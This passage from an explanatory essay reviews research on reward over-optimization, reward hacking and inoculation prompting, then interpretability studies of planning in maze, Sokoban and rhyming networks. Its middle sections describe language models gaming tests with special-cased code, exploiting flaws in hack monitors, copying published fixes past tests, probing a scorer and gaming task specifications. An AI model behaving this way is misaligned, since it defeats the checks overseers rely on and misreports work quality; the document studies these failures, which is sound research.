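In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. They also studied how much the amount of feedback matters, an effect that Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They collected 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, then measured how much the gold score improved under best-of-n and under tilting.

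They also proved a limit on the improvement, assuming that the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at most 5.2 with 500 times as many.

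This limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons to choose an answer, whether the preference is in a generator or an evaluator. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons provide no justification for moving further. In the experiments, the best gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and this curve fit the results of both methods almost equally well. With the smallest proxy and error-free comparisons, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting.

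Aouad and colleagues calculated the tilt by giving more weight to some of the 8,192 answers and less to others, rather than by training a language model to produce the tilted answers. The close match therefore confirms that the two ways of selecting answers have much the same limits. But real training can also change the content of a model's reasoning before it answers, and reweighting finished answers can't show that.

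### Honest answers reached by suspicious thoughts

The studies so far looked only at finished answers. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues published *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment on the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They tested whether a model could learn to do this without ever being rewarded for it.

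The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, the model has to hack by writing a special rule for that input.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it needed special rules for the wrong ones, and that it would not get a reward otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time.
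2. They took up to ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and a correct program.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these examples. In one version, the instruction to pass the tests stayed in the prompt. In the other, they removed it, which they call *re-contextualization*.

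Training on examples without hacks reduced hacking when the instruction was left in. But when the instruction was removed, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, and almost as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only hacks.

The reasoning in the examples suggests why. In half of the examples, the reasoning mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct program anyway. Someone grading only the program would see nothing wrong. But training also made the model more likely to think of getting around the test, and because the prompt didn't include the instruction, the model learned to think of this without being told to.

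This is probably the most direct evidence from language models that training on good outcomes can change which plans a model considers. It resembles the story of value-child, in which what the child thinks about next matters more than any comparison of finished plans. Turner called it a win for the view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the reward.

Commenters questioned how much credit shard theory deserves. Oliver Daniels replied that people had long worried about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter noted that when a model reaches a rewarded answer through written reasoning, training makes that reasoning more likely but doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal process that produced it. Some other change to the network might make the same words more likely. Shard theory needs the claim that training strengthens the internal process,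 which the experiment supports much less strongly than the claim about written reasoning.

The researchers also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. They expected this to work poorly between different base models, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

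One commenter's explanation fits both the rises and the falls. A model that seldom reasons about tests learns to do so, and its answers change to match its reasoning. The honest answers have the larger effect on a model that already hacks often, because it has little left to learn from the reasoning.

Training on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted, would be a useful further test. Several commenters expected that this would remove most of the increase in hacking. If the increase remained, the suspicious thoughts would not be its main cause. The experiment covers only one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and its instruction deliberately drew the model's attention to the tests. The researchers said this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

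### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

If removing an instruction can teach a model to misbehave unprompted, adding one might prevent it. In *inoculation prompting*, trainers whose examples contain a flaw add a request for that flaw to each training prompt, then leave the request out when people use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes such methods as changing the context in which a model learns from its data.

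In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, entirely on solutions to coding problems that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer and so failed on other inputs. Ordinary training on these solutions taught the model to cheat. When each training prompt asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model cheated less afterward and solved more problems correctly than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four versions of this request, it also solved more than it had before any of this training, presumably because the bad examples still taught it to follow instructions and write working code.

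Requests unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using a different prompt in training. But the wording mattered in ways that would be hard to guess. In another test, users were always right during training, and the model learned to agree with them. Telling it in training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency later, but the same instruction with "respond" in place of "behave" worked much less well.

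In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in a simpler case how selective the method can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. After training with prompts stating that it always spoke Spanish, it answered in English, still often in capitals. After training with prompts stating that it always wrote in capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

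Their explanation is that training changes a model mostly when the examples contain text the model thought unlikely. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, and a request raises this to 90%. In standard training on examples, the push toward Spanish is proportional to one minus its probability, so the request reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. Training with the request therefore does little to make the model answer in Spanish in general. The same reasoning explains the result from Azarbal and colleagues. Removing the instruction to pass the tests made thoughts about tests less likely, so training on those thoughts changed the model more.

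Tan and colleagues also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehavior on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habit, and wrote insecure code even without the added sentence.

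But Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the wider problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that various system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), including a harmless one, made inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 behave badly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that statements phrased like the training request can trigger the behavior even when they mean the opposite.

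In shard theory's terms, inoculation seems to change which contexts activate a learned influence while leaving much of the influence in place. Similarly, the man who is abusive only in one vacation home would pass any test held elsewhere. So a low rate of bad behavior under ordinary prompts is weak evidence about what the model would do under unusual ones.

Inoculation has also had mixed results in reinforcement learning, where a model's own successful attempts become its training examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models on an arithmetic task hacked nearly 100% of the time during training, when the prompt pointed to a loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that part of the prompt. *Steering RL training*, which compares several defenses against hacking, found that inoculation gave only modest protection and made the model somewhat worse at coding, and that its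 results varied a lot between runs. Penalizing suspected hacks worked better than leaving them out of the training data.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that teaching the lesson separately, by training a model on specially written documents, does not inoculate it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The request may need to be present when the model learns from the hack, as Tan and colleagues' explanation would also suggest.

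According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic states in its risk reports that it used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that a large developer finds the method useful, but not how much it affected those models' behavior.

### Whether trained agents think of attacking the evaluator

In his reply to Shah, Turner predicted that an agent rewarded for getting diamonds would rarely think of attacking its diamond evaluator, while one rewarded for a high reading would think of it more readily.

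In practice it is hard to reward an agent for the task itself. Trainers reward code that passes tests, which is the same as rewarding good code only if the tests are right. Azarbal and colleagues came closest to removing this difference by keeping only honest programs. The model still learned to think about getting around the tests, because such thoughts had preceded the programs that training reinforced. This supports Turner's view that an agent's ideas depend on its history, but it makes the prediction less reassuring. To produce an agent that rarely thinks of attacking its evaluator, trainers would have to watch its reasoning as well as its results.

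When training does reward hacks, models differ in how easily they find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. Training on examples of some exploits made them much better at using others, but again only when the prompt asked for hacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized to new exploits much more readily.

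Qwen's slow learning is consistent with the point that reinforcement can't strengthen a plan until the agent tries it, but it may have nothing to do with caring about good code. A model that hasn't learned about an exploit will also fail to propose it, and a hint is then enough to remove the protection. Evidence for Turner's explanation would require a model that has learned about an exploit and can use it, but still seldom generates plans that use it during ordinary work.

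Developers can't count on models being slow to find exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on its model of that name, describes a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. When the task was to repair faulty software, the model sometimes copied a published fix instead of working out its own, and the tests could not detect the copying. Xiaomi's response included new training examples in which the model reflects on the faulty reasoning, rewrites that step and continues the task as specified. Xiaomi says these examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure for their effect separate from that of other changes.

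Xiaomi's method treats the generator as the source of the problem. The usual alternative is to improve the evaluator by adding a monitor that detects hacks and penalizing the model for those it finds. In *Steering RL training*, some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Turner would expect this, because their reward depended partly on the monitor's verdict.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay, argues that adding monitors can't change the basic problem, because the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward and training pushes the model to exploit errors in the combined reward. The essay calls good behavior "metastable" under such training, like a ball resting in a shallow dip with a deeper one nearby. A better monitor raises the ridge between them, but enough training pressure can still push the ball over it.

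Turner could accept this picture but deny that an agent has to keep being pushed, because an agent that never tries the exploit never receives the reward for it. The disagreement then depends on how often a model tries new kinds of plan during training, and on whether it stays cautious after a hack is rewarded. The experiments with Qwen and GPT-OSS suggest that this can differ a great deal between models that face the same exploits.

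METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand the test's scorer. This looks like the behavior Turner expected of an agent trained on ratings, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether Turner was right. Nobody ran the same test on otherwise identical agents with a different training history, and an incident that attracts an investigation is poor evidence of how often such thoughts occur in ordinary work.

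A fairer test would adapt the earlier comparison between an agent trained on diamonds and one trained on the reading of a diamond counter, using two copies of one language model. Both copies would need the same knowledge of how to fool a scorer. The researchers would also need to control what the copies' reasoning mentioned during training, because of what Azarbal and colleagues found. Finally, they would need to count how often each copy considered fooling the scorer and decided against it.

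### After training stops

Putting a preference in the generator does not prevent over-optimization while the same flawed feedback keeps training it. The evidence is strong, because over-optimization appears with and without a separate reward model, and across several methods and model sizes. The protection that training did provide came from stopping early, getting more or fresher feedback, and changing the training prompts.

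Turner's claim is mainly about an agent that already has its values and is deciding what to think about. Once training stops, the generator's probabilities stop shifting. In the four-plan example, the woman would stay in whichever row of the table she had reached. If she stopped after two rounds, plan D would remain at 0.2%. A model whose developers stop training at the peak of the gold score keeps the errors it has learned so far, but it doesn't acquire more from the reward model.

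Other kinds of selection can continue after training. In best-of-n sampling, a company might have a finished model write 1,000 answers and keep the one its reward model scores highest, which restores the selection pressure that ended with training. Something similar can happen within a single conversation. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, an earlier study of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, let the models attempt a task, reflect on the result and try again. Some attempts gamed the specification, meeting the letter of the task but not its purpose, though the researchers had not trained the models to do this. The networks did not change between attempts, but the growing record of earlier attempts was enough to change which plans the models generated next.

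This is a problem for anyone who expects a trained generator to stay as safe as it was when training ended. But these models were not the reflective agents in Turner's argument. They had been told to keep improving their attempts, and there is no sign that they predicted where a line of thought would lead and avoided it for that reason. The over-optimization studies can't test this ability, because they score what a model writes and never let it choose whether to examine its evaluator.

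Researchers could offer that choice to a model after its training has ended. They could give it a long task, a working scorer and permission to inspect the scorer's code, and let it think for ten minutes in some runs and ten hours in others. If values in the generator protect an agent in the way Turner describes, the longer runs should contain more ideas about the task but hardly any more about the scorer. If the protection comes only from a short search, attacks on the scorer should be more common in the longer runs.

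## What the insides of trained networks show

A record of how the woman spends her evenings can't show whether her values shape which ideas she has or only grade them afterward, and nobody can watch the ideas form in her head. But researchers can read every number an artificial network computes, change some of them in the middle of a decision, and let the network continue.

This lets researchers test the question directly by finding the part of the network that represents a value, changing it, and seeing what happens to the plans. The network should form different plans if values steer generation, but should form the same plans and carry out a different one if values only grade finished plans. In the woman's case, weakening whatever represents her affection for her sister would either keep her from thinking of the call or lead her to think of it and decide against it.

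To run this test, researchers have to read the network's plans as well as its actions, and change a value without changing its beliefs. If the woman came to believe that her sister was on a plane, she might stop thinking of ringing her, but every theory predicts that. Studies of mazes, box-pushing puzzles and rhymes each meet some of these conditions.

### Two goals in a maze

Turner supervised one of the first attempts, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner.

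The researchers ran the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the network more than cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. An agent that only wanted to reach cheese quickly would have no reason to make this distinction. We would expect it from a shard activated by the sight of nearby cheese, like the candy rule that fires when candy is in view.

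The network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through, which correspond roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values that moved with the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels mostly track the cheese but also carry other information.

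The researchers then raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must track it too.

These edits changed the network's belief about where the cheese was. Another edit looks more like changing a value. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but it often behaved as if it had not seen any. Adding the difference had no effect, though it should have strengthened the pursuit if the difference measured how much the network valued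 cheese.

Mini and colleagues also found an edit that drew the network to the corner, and combining it with the subtraction produced both effects. Their study is good evidence for one part of shard theory, since a single network had two context-dependent goals that researchers could influence separately. It can't show whether those goals shaped plans, because the researchers studied the network's moves and did not look for plans inside it.

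### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a kind of network that plays Sokoban very well. It has no built-in planner or model of the game. Training rewards it for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and subtracts a little for every step. The DRC processes the board several times before each move, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start. This looks like planning, but a large collection of good habits might produce the same behavior.

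Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans inside a DRC. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

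The researchers could then watch the routes form before the player moved. Several routes grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted the player's later actions better.

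To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. Without any edits, the network took the short way. The researchers then added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. The network now chose the long way in 90% to 99% of levels where the choice was about the player's path, and in 56% to 81% where it was about a box's path, depending on the layer they edited. Adding random patterns of similar strength led it to choose the long way in 4% to 34% of levels. In the examples they give, the decoded plan also switched to the long way.

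The edits therefore changed which plan formed, and the action followed. But the researchers edited the plan itself, not a value. It is as if someone put the thought of the hall into the woman's mind and she went on to think of the phone. That would show that her thoughts guide what she does, but not whether affection for her sister would have prompted that thought.

### Activity that predicts but does little

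Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits to a DRC they had trained, on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate even 50 steps ahead. They also compared how well several probes predicted the future with how often editing the matching activity changed what the player did. The prediction score in the table is an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. The last column counts an edit as successful if it could produce at least one of the possible alternatives.

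| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edit changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the player | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The second and third probes predict fairly well, yet editing the activity they read has little effect. A researcher who had only decoded the network's activity would have counted all four as parts of its plan. In a later study, the same group found that probes also pick up activity that only correlates with the plan. Editing the particular channels that represent the player's path changed the action 53% of the time, compared with 21% using the probe. A failed edit can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use a representation or that the researchers edited the wrong activity.

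Edits can also push a network into states that would never arise naturally. Strong edits sometimes made the player move at random, while weak ones had no effect. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually replaced the inferior plan they had imposed with a better one. It also tended to resist edits that would leave a box stuck. Some part of the network may evaluate each plan and reject bad ones, or the network may have malfunctioned because the researchers had usually changed only one square while activity on other squares still described the old plan. The resistance is consistent both with values shaping plans as they form and with values grading finished plans.

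The same network had learned to take extra time to plan. The player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan was worse than usual, and it then grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar moments in other levels. Making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network thus spent longer planning when its plan was poor, as an agent following Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of computation would. A probe for whether the player was circling performed poorly, which suggests a habit like Bill's more than an explicit decision to pause and plan.

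### How routes grow and compete

None of this shows how the network chooses one route. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an evaluator in 2024. A DRC has an output that predicts how much reward is still to come, which helps with training but does not choose moves. A probe could recover this prediction almost perfectly from the whole board, probably by counting the squares the player had yet to cross. The researchers found no sign that the network stored a separate value for each possible route. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best.

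A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the connections inside the same network and worked out much of the procedure. Each of the important channels stands for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. A route develops as follows:

1. Boxes and targets raise the numbers on the squares next to them, which starts short pieces of route at both ends.
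2. Learned connections extend each piece by a square at a time. They favor going straight on over turning.
3. If a piece runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number. The connections that extend routes also carry this number back along the piece, erasing its last few steps. Another branch can then grow in its place.
4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.
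5. Other channels copy the box's route into a path for the player, and from that path the network extracts the next move.

Some channels represent moves to be made much later, and these channels are not part of the competition in step 4. The network can therefore plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

The researchers tested several parts of this process by interfering with them. When they cleared what the 59 channels that hold routes had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 58% fewer levels. Clearing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced the number solved by 11%. In one level, the researchers changed the negative numbers near a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of change stopped the network from erasing blocked routes in 85% of cases for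 the channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for those that hold imminent ones. When the researchers cut the connections by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active together.

So the network holds competing candidate routes at once, which the 2024 study had not found. The numbers that represent a route also encode how strongly the network favors it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a Q function, which estimates how good each action would be in each situation. If the generator and the evaluator share the same numbers, a probe for a separate score for each plan would find none.

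### A preference for short routes

The clearest evidence that values shape which plans are generated concerns route length. Each step reduces the reward, so training favors short routes, and the network normally finds them. It settles on short routes because it finishes them sooner, and the first complete route suppresses the others. If both ends of a route grow by one square per pass, the ends of a 7-square route meet after four passes and those of a 13-square route after seven. An evaluator could instead favor short routes by giving longer ones lower marks, but the researchers found no such penalty in the numbers that represent routes.

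In one test, researchers placed two incomplete routes in the network's starting state, one 7 squares long and the other 13, with two squares missing from each. Both were completed at the same time, and the network chose the longer one. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. The network favored the route closer to completion, and when both finished together, the longer one had a stronger signal.

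The player's tendency to choose short routes reflects a value, or at least a learned preference, that acts almost entirely through generation. A score for finished routes could predict the player's choices in ordinary levels, but it would predict the wrong choices once someone interfered with the half-built routes. The experiment therefore helps determine whether the preference shapes which routes are generated or grades finished ones, which observing normal behavior cannot do.

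The rest of the procedure involves a lot of evaluation. Walls count against the pieces of route that run into them, and stronger pieces suppress weaker ones. These evaluations apply to fragments while the plan is forming, as does value-child's cringe at the thought of daydreaming. Nobody has found a part of the network that scores complete plans, so the network fits the strong form of Turner's claim. It also supports Shah's point that evaluation inside a generator is still evaluation.

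The way the network stops searching may offer Turner some support. It settles on a route once one has pulled ahead, and doesn't keep looking for the route with the highest numbers. A strange route with enormous numbers would do no harm if the search ended before reaching it. But the evaluation still has errors, even though it takes place inside the generator. In the experiment with half-built routes, the network preferred a route that was nearly twice as long because its connections are biased in how strongly they extend straight lines. In ordinary levels, moving the player by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the network's plan for no good reason.

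Nobody has yet run the full test on this network, because the researchers altered walls and half-built routes, which are not values. The test would be possible in a variant of the game where training gave twice as much reward for boxes on red targets as for boxes on blue ones. Researchers could look for the trained network's representation of that difference and reverse it. If the value steers generation, routes should then start growing from the blue targets earlier or more strongly. If the value scores finished routes, routes to both colors should grow as before, and the network should choose the blue ones at the end.

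The network also has only one task, so researchers cannot test whether damage to it spoils planning for one goal but not another. It therefore provides little evidence on whether one planner serves many goals, as Ruthenis expects. The group found similar channels and competition in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points, so the main findings are not specific to one training run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man.

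These are all small games. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, a plan is a path across it, and each square's future depends mainly on its neighbors. A network built from grids can therefore represent its plan directly on a map of the board. Planning an evening or a career has no such map, and the hard part is often thinking of a step that nothing in view suggests.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models have an open-ended choice of what to write. They produce text one piece at a time, so a model writing a rhyming couplet could start the second line without a rhyme in mind and look for one only when it reached the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does instead. The paper traces how features, patterns of internal activity that stand for recognizable concepts, influence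 one another and the model's output.

In the main example, the first line of a rhyming couplet is about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the start of the line, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although "green" did not rhyme.

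The edits changed what the model wrote, including words well before the rhyme. This favors the view that values shape which plans are generated, since the last word acted as a goal that shaped the rest of the line, much as a route in Sokoban grows backward from its target. The "green" line is especially informative because a strong final check on whether the planned line rhymed should have rejected "green" before the model started writing toward it. But such a check may exist, and the researchers' edit may have overridden it.

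As in Sokoban, the researchers changed a candidate but not the preference behind it. That preference, for lines that rhyme and make sense, presumably explains why "rabbit" and "habit" came up and "green" did not. The two words might have come up because the model mostly generates rhymes at that point, or because it activates many words weakly and quickly suppresses those that don't fit. On the second account, the model evaluates candidates before it writes anything, and the words it seems to generate are just those left after that evaluation.

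The evidence is also narrower than that from Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an analysis of a network's connections applies to every input. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude study as qualitative and proposes much simpler measures of such planning, which it applies to rhyming and question answering.

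A project description on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, reports that adding a suitable pattern to a model's activity works well to make it rhyme with a whole family of words. Such an edit is a promising tool here because it changes a standard that many different last words could meet, which is closer to changing a value than inserting "green" is. Researchers could measure which rhyming words are active in the model at the start of the line. If the edit steers generation, words from the new family should become active first. If it changes only how the model scores its ideas, the old rhymes should still appear before the model rejects them for new ones.
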